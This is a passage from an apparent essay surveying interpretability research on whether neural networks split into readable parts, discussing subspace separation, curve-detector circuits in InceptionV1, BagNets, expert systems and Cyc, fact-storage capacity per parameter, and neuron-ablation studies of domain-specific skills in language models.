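The main comparison used networks trained on 11 tasks from neuroscience, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Saha and colleagues trained some networks with *softplus* neurons, which turn negative totals into values near zero, and others with *tanh* neurons, which squeeze every total to between −1 and 1. Earlier researchers had found clear groups of specialised neurons in softplus networks but not in tanh networks. The table gives the scores for separating the two tasks.

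| Division | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better way to sort the tanh neurons reached only 0.08. Someone who switched off neurons one group at a time would have concluded that the tanh networks had no modules, although a rotation reveals a fairly clear separation. The softplus column shows that the fitting is imperfect. Every rotation is an allowed linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation, but the linear map Saha and colleagues found scored slightly lower than their rotation.

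These scores are for one pair of tasks with nothing in common. Saha and colleagues also tried pairs that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. No method scored above about 0.05 on those pairs in either kind of network. The network may be reusing the same part for both tasks, but the low scores can't confirm that, because the fitting might have missed a division that exists.

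### Retrieval in vision and language models

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces in existing image and language models. They write in their abstract that ablation can impair these functions separately, but they ablated only the recurrent networks. For the larger image and language models, they measured *retrieval*, which is whether an item's nearest neighbours in a subspace share the relevant property with it.

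For images, the two properties were content and style. The test images were 100 photographs, each rendered in 100 painting styles, so every image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. In an image recogniser called Swin-Base, after a linear map, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style about 16 times as often as its neighbours in the content subspace did. Neighbours in the content subspace shared its content about five times as often as those in the style subspace. A rotation gave ratios of 7.2 for style and 2.6 for content, and sorting neurons gave about 1 for both. Most of the other image models showed the same pattern, but in the ResNet family even linear maps left both ratios close to 1.

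The language experiment compared syntax and meaning. Each sentence had paraphrases with the same meaning and other sentences with the same grammatical template but different words. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the linear map gave a syntax subspace that was far better than the meaning subspace at finding sentences with the same grammar. The syntax subspace's advantage was 0.94, on a scale where 1 means that the meaning subspace never found them. The meaning subspace's advantage at finding paraphrases was 0.66. Sorting neurons gave 0.33 for syntax and 0.16 for meaning. The result for meaning is less impressive because paraphrases often share many words. Word overlap is a less likely explanation for the syntax result, since sentences with the same template had few words in common.

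Retrieval shows that information is present in a subspace, but the model may not use it from there. In the motion and colour networks, for example, a single direction in the activations predicted 77% of the variation in motion evidence, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Only removing larger subspaces, of about 15 dimensions, had a substantial effect. Removing the content, style, syntax or meaning subspaces might likewise have little effect or a substantial one. Saha and colleagues suggest testing whether removing the content subspace damages object recognition but leaves judgements of texture intact.

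### Whether a fitted map finds or imposes structure

A map with enough freedom might produce a division that the network doesn't have. Saha and colleagues tested for this in several ways. In the motion and colour networks, fitted maps averaged 0.26 in this comparison, while random maps with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001 and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01. When they shuffled the content and style labels of the images, the retrieval ratios fell to about 1. They also tried to separate the exact content of digit images from the digit's identity. The method failed, as it should, because the content determines the identity.

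These controls make it unlikely that the separations are pure artefacts. But the researchers still choose which two functions to look for. Shuffled labels correspond to nothing in the images, so it isn't surprising that no map separates them. A harder test would be to try many other real properties, such as indoor against outdoor scenes or large objects against small ones. If most of those separate too, content and style are one workable division among many, and may not be distinct parts of the network at all.

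The fitting also favours separation. For the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues checked each map every 100 rounds and kept the version with the best estimated dissociation. They tested that version on new trials, so the final scores fairly measure the maps they chose, but those maps are the most modular descriptions they could find.

Stretching is a bigger worry for the retrieval results. Some of the linear maps for images stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another. Nearest neighbours depend on distances after the map, so a faint pattern could dominate those distances even if it has no effect on later layers. Saha and colleagues also found good separation with much milder maps, which reduces this concern but doesn't rule it out.

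Even a genuine subspace may not reduce how much a reader has to read. A complete map for 256 neurons has 256 × 256 = 65,536 numbers, as many as the recurrent weights between those neurons. A reader interested in a single 15-dimensional subspace needs only about 7,700 numbers to extract it and put it back. But a separable subspace is not yet an interface module, because a reader can use those numbers to find the information about motion but not to learn how the network computes it or what the rest of the network relies on.

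### Groups of neurons with labels

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, divided language models into groups that sound much more like software modules. They ran 7,000 prompts through models from the Qwen2.5 family and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each prompt, relative to its own average. An algorithm then sorted neurons and prompts into matching groups:

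1. Start with a rough grouping of both the neurons and the prompts.
2. Move each neuron to the group that most improves the overall score. The score rises when neurons respond strongly to the prompts in their own group, and when the groups are similar in size.
3. Move each prompt in the same way.
4. Repeat until nothing moves.

To name the groups, Yu and colleagues gave another language model the prompts that activated each group most and asked what those prompts had in common. The labels included "Creative Writing & Narrative Generation" and "Algorithmic & Competitive Programming Problems". The labels became narrower as the number of groups increased. For example, when the number rose from ten to twenty, a programming group was replaced by separate groups for debugging and software systems.

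The groups carry information about the prompts, which came from seven categories such as coding, mathematics and translation. A simple classifier using the average activity of 15 groups in the largest model picked the right category for 82% of new prompts, compared with 14% for guessing. With groups from a standard clustering method it got 79%, so most of this success doesn't depend on the new algorithm.

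Much of the tidiness comes from the method. It assigns every neuron to exactly one group, so the groups can't overlap even if the functions do. Yu and colleagues describe this as a simplification and suggest looking afterwards for other groups that each neuron takes part in. They also set the number of groups by hand, and dividing the neurons into more groups will usually give narrower ones, whether or not the model has a hierarchy. The labelling model was instructed to look for something in common, and Yu and colleagues don't report how it labelled randomly chosen neurons.

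Each label describes the prompts that activate a group of neurons, which is a weaker claim than saying what the neurons do. One group is labeled "Short, Direct Queries", which is a kind of input and not obviously a function. Neurons that respond to stories might help write them, or might only detect that the user has asked for one. Yu and colleagues report no ablations that would distinguish these possibilities. To show that the creative-writing neurons help write stories, someone would have to switch them off and find that the model's stories get worse while the programs it writes still work.

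## Whether image recognition divides into readable parts

Researchers described objects as hierarchies of parts long before neural networks could recognise photographs. Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that people recognise an object by dividing it into simple solids such as bricks, cones and bent cylinders, which he called *geons*. A cylinder with a curved handle is a cup if the handle is on its side and a bucket if the handle goes over the top. He thought 36 geons at most would be enough. Allowing for different sizes and ways of joining, he estimated that two geons can form about 75,000 objects, more than twice the 30,000 or so kinds that people recognise.

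Geons are very easy for a reader to understand, but a program also has to find them in an image. Researchers managed this with clean line drawings. In photographs, shadows and surface markings create edges that belong to no geon, and real outlines fade into the background. Geons also can't distinguish a spaniel from a setter, because both dogs consist of similar solids in similar places.

*Deformable part models* did work on photographs. In *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part-Based Models*, Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2010) used a coarse template for the whole object and finer templates for its parts, which could shift a little, as if on springs. At each position in the image, their program calculated:

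score = match of the whole + the sum, over all parts, of (match of the part − penalty for being out of place)

On a bicycle seen from the side, two of the parts might cover the wheels. The parts were learned from boxes that people had drawn around whole objects, so nothing guaranteed that a part would match something people have a name for. The templates used a hand-designed summary of which way the edges run in each small square of the image, rather than raw pixels.

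These models led object detection for several years. On a standard test with 20 kinds of object, a late version had an average precision of about 34%, where 100% means ranking every real object above every false alarm. In 2014 a detector called R-CNN, built on a trained network, reached about 58%. Girshick and colleagues then replaced the part model's hand-designed edge summary with features from a trained network, which raised its score to about 45%. A large share of the gap therefore came from the hand-designed lowest level, not from the division into parts.

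Networks soon became the main method for image classification too. The Register (2019) reports that by 2017 most entrants in the yearly ImageNet contest were over 95% accurate. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's five highest-ranked labels.

### Hinton's pedestrian

This history seems to support Hinton's remark that simple rules for spotting a pedestrian would have been found long ago if they existed. Such rules would have been worth a great deal to carmakers, and capable people looked for them.

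*Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) describes a fairly simple rule for detecting people in photographs. The program summarised the edges in a window of 64 by 128 pixels as 3,780 numbers, multiplied each number by a learned weight, added up the results and reported a person if the total was high enough. It missed about 10% of the people in the test photographs when set to give one false alarm per 10,000 windows. In a later comparison on video filmed from a moving car, the same method missed about two thirds of the pedestrians.

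But a hierarchy of 100,000 rules isn't a simple rule. The failure of short rules is good evidence that, at useful accuracy, L is more than a few programmers can write by hand. It doesn't show that a long set of rules would be unreadable piece by piece. Hinton's argument therefore supports the objection's premises about length more than its premise about understanding. Trained networks are a better place to look for readable pieces, because they succeed at recognizing images.

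### A circuit that people rewrote by hand

The most thorough attempt to find readable parts in an image recogniser concerns InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014 with roughly 7 million weights. Each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so it can detect a pattern anywhere. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten neurons in the fifth layer, each of which responds to curves at a different orientation.

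They first tested whether the neurons detect curves. When they adjusted an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, the result was always a curve. Drawings of curves could push a neuron to 24 standard deviations above its average activation, and changing their colour or brightness made little difference. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. Strong activations came almost entirely from curves. Weak activations were far more common, and many came from images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. Weighted by the size of the activation, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. Some of the rest was labelling error, because the photographs often contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

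Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, explain how to read the *circuit* behind these neurons, meaning the earlier features that feed them and the weights in between:

1. Neurons in the first layer respond to edges, which are changes from dark to light in a particular direction.
2. Later neurons combine edges into lines and small, rough curves.
3. Each curve detector in the fifth layer has a 5-by-5 grid of weights for each rough-curve neuron. If the two prefer similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid themselves form a curve, so the detector adds up evidence for a curve at each point along its path.
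4. If the rough-curve neuron prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the path are negative, so a curve bending the wrong way reduces the activation.

The researchers then tried to rebuild the circuit without copying its weights. They wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers (Olah 2020, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*). *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues 2021) compared the two versions on drawn curves and found that the hand-written neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of sizes and orientations.

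It is less clear how well the hand-written neurons would do inside the full network. Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, says the circuit has about 50,000 parameters and that inserting the hand-written neurons "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. It gives no figure, and it lists as an open problem how much performance a hand-written version can recover, especially if it also handles colour. The original neurons handled colours and textures that the hand-written ones did not.

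The circuit has 50,000 parameters, about 0.7% of the network, but a small program could generate them because the ten detectors are nearly rotated copies of each other, as are many of the neurons that feed them. A reader who understands one detector therefore understands most of how the other nine work. Here a trained network has a description much shorter than its list of weights, at least if the description only has to be approximate.

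Finding that description took a lot of work. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten neurons but spent months, though they say they understood the basics at first glance. In slides from 2020, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. He also wrote that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network.

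Later work has also revised what the parts are. The ten neurons leave gaps between some orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found additional detectors in those gaps by using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats the whole family as one part. Its method looks for small groups of directions instead of single ones, and one group covers every orientation.

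That group also explains why some curve neurons respond to two opposite orientations. For a curve at angle θ, cos θ changes sign when the curve turns by 180 degrees, but cos 2θ stays the same. *Structuring Sparsity* finds both kinds of pattern in the group, and these neurons use the kind that repeats every 180 degrees. The 2020 interpretation was therefore broadly right about what this part of the network does, but a single neuron was probably the wrong unit of analysis.

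### Windows, wheels and dogs

Higher up in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars. Its weights from the previous layer are positive for windows near the top of its field of view and for wheels near the bottom. This arrangement is close to what a programmer might write and resembles a deformable part model with learned templates.

In the next layer, the network spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate car neuron. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition*, the storage of more features than there are neurons. They think it saves neurons, and that later layers can usually still distinguish cars from dogs because the two seldom appear in the same place.

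Superposition makes the network much harder to read. One neuron in a later layer responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons have five unrelated meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and a reader can't consider them one at a time. A reader can understand how the car detector works, but to learn how the rest of the network uses it, they have to separate the car signal from the dog signals mixed with it. Gorton's sparse autoencoders separated some mixed neurons into cleaner features, though not all.

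The dog detectors contain a more elaborate hierarchy. Over several layers, InceptionV1 has one pathway for dog heads facing left and a mirror-image pathway for heads facing right. Each inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to either. A "head with neck" neuron responds only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. Olah's slides show that removing the neuron for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. This is better evidence than a plausible diagram because the interpretation of the circuit predicted the effect of the removal.

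Some of these parts recur in other networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four networks of different designs, but called their evidence for recurrence anecdotal. More support comes from *vision transformers*, which cut an image into square patches and exchange information between them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, found a circuit in one that builds lines from contrasts and curves from lines, much as InceptionV1 does.

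Kim and colleagues had people label about 6,600 features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from every layer of three transformers. To explain a decision, they start at the last layer, keep the few features that matter most to the answer, and work backwards, keeping the features that most affect those already chosen. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the first six layers contribute mainly "green". "Round" appears next and narrows to "round fruit", followed by a feature specific to Granny Smiths.

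They also measured how much of the model's output such circuits preserve when every other feature stays at its typical value. The average was 94% for a standard transformer, compared with 61% for circuits made of neurons and 30% for randomly chosen features. This average covers circuits of many sizes, so it doesn't measure how much the apple diagram preserves with only three features per layer. The method also bypasses the components that compute between layers, so it can show that "round" contributes to "round fruit" but not how.

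### Separate systems for faces and objects

The clearest evidence that visual tasks can be separated comes from Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*. They trained one network to identify more than 1,700 people from their faces, a second to name more than 400 kinds of object, and a third, of the same design, to do both. The features learned by each single-task network worked poorly for the other task. The third network did about as well on each task as the network trained only for that task.

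To see how the third network did this, Dobs and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer by how much removing them hurt each task. They then switched off the top fifth for one task at a time. In early layers, this hurt both tasks. In later layers, it mainly hurt the task whose neurons were switched off, whether face or object recognition. Nothing in the network's design required this double dissociation. It is stronger evidence than the content and style subspaces that Saha and colleagues found in image models, because Dobs and colleagues tested what happens when a part is missing.

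Other categories, such as food and cars, separated to varying degrees, so faces may be an unusually favourable case. The face photographs also came from a different collection, which could have made the two tasks easier to separate. Each of the two systems is still a large network, so separating them only narrows down where to look for the reason the model confused two people.

Automatic methods can look for separate routes in much more detail. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) removes the weights that matter least to one chosen feature until only a sparse route through the network remains. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* compares such routes for whole categories and finds that two categories can share anything from under 1% to over 99% of their circuitry. It suggests that routes may interfere with each other in the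 full network, which would then need inhibition to manage the conflict. If so, a route that works alone may behave differently within the full network.

### Recognition without arrangement

The dog and car circuits suggest that recognising an object means finding its parts in the right arrangement, but many ImageNet images can be classified without checking the arrangement. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built *BagNets*, networks that score each small patch of an image for each of the 1,000 labels without using the rest of the image. A BagNet then averages each label's scores over the patches and picks the label with the highest average.

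With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the image, the correct label was among the top five guesses 87.6% of the time. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. The patches that counted most were sometimes not part of the object. For example, fingers against a greenish background were evidence for a tench, a fish that anglers often hold up in photographs.

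A BagNet averages the scores from its patches, so a person can see exactly which patches determined its answer. In the terms used earlier for descriptions, a BagNet is closer to a list than to a hierarchy. The averaging is easy to understand, but a deep network turns the 3,267 numbers in each patch (33 × 33 pixels in three colours) into 1,000 scores, and nobody has a readable account of how it does so.

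BagNets also show that a network can do well on ImageNet without representing a dog as a head on a neck on a body, so high accuracy alone is not evidence of a hierarchy of parts. InceptionV1 does seem to have some of that structure, but researchers had to examine its internals to learn this.

### The problem of leaves

"A dog has fur, a snout and ears" is a readable rule because the reader already knows what fur looks like, which a computer doesn't. Every hierarchy ends in *leaves*, its undivided lowest-level parts, and when the rule at the top is short, the length may have moved into them. For example, a written program can call a neural network to detect fur in one line of code, but the length is then in the network.

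A chain from dogs down to pixels might go like this:

1. **Dog head.** One of InceptionV1's neurons responds to a snout, eyes and fur in the arrangement of a head. A person can state this rule and test it on new pictures.
2. **Fur.** Fur consists of many fine strands, roughly parallel, whose direction changes gradually across a surface.
3. **Strand.** A strand is a narrow band that is lighter or darker than what lies on either side of it.
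4. **Edge.** Each side of the band is an edge, a change in brightness over a short distance.
5. **Pixels.** To detect a vertical edge in a 3-by-3 square, subtract the left column from the right. If each row has brightness 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the result is 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8. An evenly lit square gives 0.

Fur is the first difficult part when reading upwards from the pixels. The definition above is readable but inaccurate. It also fits long grass, a wig and a deep carpet, and it leaves out a wet spaniel, a curly poodle and any dog slightly out of focus. Excluding the carpet takes further conditions on the strands' width and colour, how they clump and how they catch the light, and each condition has its own exceptions.

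In *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, Portilla and Simoncelli (2000) summarised a texture in about 700 statistics, which gives some idea of the description length involved. One such statistic is how strongly lines in one direction go with lines in another. A computer could use these numbers alone to generate a new image that often looked like the original texture. Each statistic is clearly defined, but the 700 numbers describe only one sample of fur, and a recogniser needs the boundary between all fur and all carpet. That boundary probably depends on many of the numbers jointly, which would make it a tangle in the sense used earlier, even though it is part of a tidy hierarchy.

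So the middle of the chain may be unreadable, with clear rules above and below it. Human ratings partly fit this. Kim and colleagues' raters, who included 16 people from outside the field, found features easier to interpret in early and late layers than in middle ones. However, the difficult features that Kim and colleagues mention, such as vanishing points and the narrow space between two objects, are not textures.

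An unreadable leaf can still be useful if its interface is reliable. Kim and colleagues found that their transformer's "freight car" feature depended on features for wheels, containers and graffiti, because freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them. They switched off features like the graffiti one in seven classes with similar problems. A score for telling the object from its usual accompaniment, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ordinary accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. They didn't need to know how the model recognises graffiti to make this repair.

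Explaining why the model mistook a carpet for a dog requires explaining the leaf itself, which a label like "fur" doesn't do. Even the curve detectors, which people understand well enough to rewrite, have a less reliable interface than their name suggests. *Curve Detectors* reports that barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The neurons also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve. Nobody has established why, but one hypothesis is that this helps the network detect fur.

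## Whether language, knowledge and reasoning divide into parts

If any part of what a language model does could be written as a readable program, grammar and facts are the obvious candidates. People have been writing grammars and encyclopedias for centuries, whereas nobody has written down exactly what fur looks like.

### Grammar and common sense written by hand

The linguist Dan Flickinger and his colleagues have been building the English Resource Grammar since the 1990s. It has a few hundred rules for forming words and phrases, and a lexicon of tens of thousands of entries. On edited text such as encyclopedia articles, it produces an analysis for more than four fifths of the sentences. Most of the rest contain a mistake, or a word or construction that the grammar doesn't yet include.

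A hand-written grammar often allows too many analyses of a sentence. "She saw the man with the telescope" has two, depending on who has the telescope, and a long sentence can have thousands. A statistical model then picks the most likely one, using weights learned from sentences that people have analysed. So even a hand-written grammar relies on learned weights to choose among its analyses.

Exceptions take up much more space in a grammar than general rules. "Kick the bucket" can mean "die", but "the bucket was kicked" normally can't, whereas "the beans were spilled" still means that a secret got out. A grammar therefore has to record what each idiom means and which grammatical changes preserve that meaning. Ordinary verbs need similar notes. English speakers can say "give a museum a painting", but with "donate" they have to say "donate a painting to a museum". The grammar ends up as a fairly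 small hierarchy of rules and a very long list of exceptions. A reader can check the entry for "donate" without looking at the rest of the list.

Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984, was an attempt to write down common sense. Over several decades and roughly 2,000 person-years of work, its staff wrote tens of millions of statements in a logical language. They sorted these into contexts called microtheories, so that Dracula can be a vampire in one context while vampires don't exist in another. Nobody can say what share of common sense Cyc covers, because there is no complete list to compare it with. Companies have used it for particular jobs, but it never reached Lenat's goal of learning the rest by reading on its own.

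At one line per statement, Cyc is about as long as Linux, and each statement is readable. Its weakness was what it could do.

### The expert-system argument

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, turns this history into a general argument against explaining language models. An *expert system* is a program that applies rules of the form "if this, then that", usually rules that its builders collected by interviewing experts. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

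1. Suppose someone could fully explain a language model.
2. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that describes what the model does on every input.
3. That set of rules would amount to an expert system.
4. Forty years of experience show that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

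Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that readable rules can't capture.

The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. In the third step, it means any set of readable rules, including ones nobody has written, but the evidence in the fourth step comes from systems people have built. Mycin, a medical program from the 1970s, had about 600 rules. Cyc had far more, but even 50 million statements at 40 bytes each would take up 2 gigabytes, a third of the size of the small language model SmolLM3.

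The way people gathered the rules matters too. Cheng quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell", and treats the failure of expert systems as large-scale confirmation. Polanyi's point explains why interviews with experts produce poor rules, but it hardly applies to rules that a machine extracts from data or from a trained network, since nobody has to state those from memory.

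A language model running on a computer is already a set of rules. It carries out a finite list of additions and multiplications on numbers of limited precision, and someone could print them all as instructions. That rule set would be exactly as capable as the model. Cheng would presumably answer that nobody could read it, which is true, but then the argument depends on what "readable" means. If it means that a person can follow each rule, the record of expert systems doesn't show what a billion such rules could do. If it means that a person can read the whole set, the argument is the original objection about length, and the reply from modular software still applies.

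Cheng also rejects the idea that a more capable system could do the explaining, because someone would then have to explain that system. But no one would have to if the explanation is a program that people can check for themselves.

Cheng makes a better argument in discussing Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese parable whose knife never grows dull. The best cut at any moment depends on many factors, such as the angle of the wrist, the gap between the bones and the direction of the muscle fibres, and the best value of each depends on all the others. Cheng grants that a thick enough manual could in theory list every case, but nobody could write it in practice, because the skill is what the earlier discussion of long descriptions called a tangle. Cheng thinks language models are also tangles, with billions of parameters all influencing each other.

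That is a claim about how trained models are organised, so experiments can test it. The record of hand-written rules gives it some support. Mehta and colleagues' agent didn't rely on interviews, yet its language programs were still much less accurate than its arithmetic programs. But a programmer can also fail at a task because it involves a very long list of separate items, even if those items don't depend on one another.

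### How much of a language model is a list

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They trained models on invented biographies, so they knew how many bits of information the text contained. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a model with 7 billion parameters. As text, 14 billion bits would be about 44 million lines, slightly more than the Linux source code.

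Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead. A string of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no pattern can shorten it. If a trained model can compress the string to 100 bits, it must have memorised the other 604. Models memorised more in total as the training data grew, up to a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

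Other set-ups give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest one-layer model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, and found between 2.0 and 2.2 bits per parameter for all but the smaller sets. Their largest set had 49,920 facts, three for each of 16,640 names. Each fact has one of these names as its answer, which takes about 14 bits to specify, so the set contains about 700,000 bits. The model had about 321,000 parameters, which gives about 2.2 bits per parameter.

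These figures show how much a model can hold when it has nothing to learn except arbitrary facts, and none of them measures what share of a real language model consists of facts. At 2 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters have room for 5.6 trillion bits, or 400 times Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that compressing trained weights to four bits each cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, which would still leave room for 140 times their estimate. The model might fill this space with more obscure facts, with skills, or with nothing useful. There are plenty of obscure facts to learn. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take a model with about a trillion parameters. Basareh and colleagues think the experiments behind that estimate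 used too little training, so a smaller model might be enough.

Experiments with real text don't settle the share either. Morris and colleagues found that models memorised particular web passages until they reached capacity. As the training set grew beyond that point, the models memorised less about individual passages and relied more on patterns that many passages share. But the study's measure of memorisation excludes anything a larger reference model could also predict, so a fact that appears in thousands of documents, such as the capital of France, counts as general knowledge.

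Basareh and colleagues also tested facts that followed a rule, for example that if A is B's sibling, then B is A's. Models could learn these sets with narrower layers than they needed for random sets of the same size, presumably by storing part of the information as a rule instead of listing every fact. The advantage appeared only after a thorough search for the best training settings.

If most of L, the irreducible length of a language task, turned out to be a list of facts, a program for the task could be easier to read. It could keep the facts in a database, where people could look up and correct any entry, and the part that needs study might be much shorter. A trained network doesn't come with such entries, though. In the model with 49,920 facts, nearly 99% of the parameters form a table that gives each name a row of 19 numbers. No single row contains a fact, and the answer appears only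 when the remaining 4,617 parameters combine the rows for a name and a relation. Someone would have to extract the facts before anyone could read them, and the list still wouldn't explain how the model reasons with them.

### Separate neurons for separate skills

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether different skills use different parts of a model. Han and colleagues gave six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks from four domains. They chose these domains because a different network in the human brain appears to support each one. Eight tasks involve language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty involve formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and short computer programs), nine involve physical objects, and nine involve people's feelings, beliefs and relationships.

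Every task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different right answers. After "The keys on the table", the next word should be "are", but after "The key on the table" it should be "is". To find out how much one neuron contributes, a researcher could run the model on the first sentence with that neuron's activation from the second, and see how far the preference for "are" falls. But these models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons of the kind Han and colleagues studied, so this would take millions of runs. *Attribution patching* estimates the effect of every neuron at once:

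score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer rises with the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each extra unit adds 0.4 to the preference for "are". Its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron scores zero if it responds to plurals but doesn't influence the verb, or if it influences the verb but has the same activation for both sentences. The method assumes that a neuron's effect is proportional to the change in its activation, which is only roughly true.

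Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains.

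Overlap doesn't show that the neurons affect performance, so the researchers also tested all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks by ablation. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a second task, and set those neurons to the activations they would have had on the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

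| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |
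| All tasks | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |

This is much stronger evidence of separability than the syntax and meaning subspaces that Saha and colleagues found, because here the researchers changed the model's answers by intervening on it. It also counts against the idea that everything in a language model depends on everything else.

The averages somewhat overstate the result. Formal reasoning accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs, and some of its tasks are the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. If the four domains are weighted equally, the average loss within a domain is about 19 points. For social reasoning, losses inside and outside the domain didn't differ by a statistically significant amount.

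The size of the loss also depends heavily on the type of ablation. Swapping in activations from the other version of a problem removes the neurons' usual contribution and also pushes the model towards a wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to their average activation in one 32-billion-parameter model, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the loss within physical reasoning fell from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses in other domains were smaller still, so the domains remained separable. But the model could evidently do most of its physical reasoning without the neurons that scored highest on a related physical task.

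### Whether the wording explains the separation

Tasks in the same domain tend to share words and layouts. Physical problems mention charcoal and bath tubs, social problems mention people, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. The neurons might therefore separate topics or formats instead of kinds of reasoning.

Han and colleagues checked this by running the same analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both versions of a problem right 77% of the time on the language tasks, but less than 10% of the time in each of the other domains, where guessing would get 25%. It scored below chance because it usually chose the same answer for both versions. Its overlaps separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but hardly separated those three from each other. So the test problems alone don't produce the four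 domains.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. If a model gives the same answer to both versions of a problem, attribution patching has little difference to trace, and most of the neurons it picks may be noise. A large model could still group problems by topic in ways that GPT-2 can't.

Han and colleagues also checked the role of topic more directly. They grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures that range from shared vocabulary to the meaning of whole sentences. They then scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while the best prompt measure, sentence meaning, scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. This link between domain and shared neurons was weakest after allowing for sentence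 meaning, so topic probably explains only part of the pattern. Differences in answer format are harder to rule out as an explanation. Researchers could test this by putting physical and social problems into exactly the same template and seeing whether their neurons still differ.

### What low overlap means for a reader

An overlap of 12.9% within a domain means that the parts are reused only to a limited extent. If two related tasks have 1,000 top neurons each, they share about 230, so someone who had studied all the important neurons for one task would find that more than three quarters of those for the other were new. Some skills may share more. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) reports such sharing across types of agreement.

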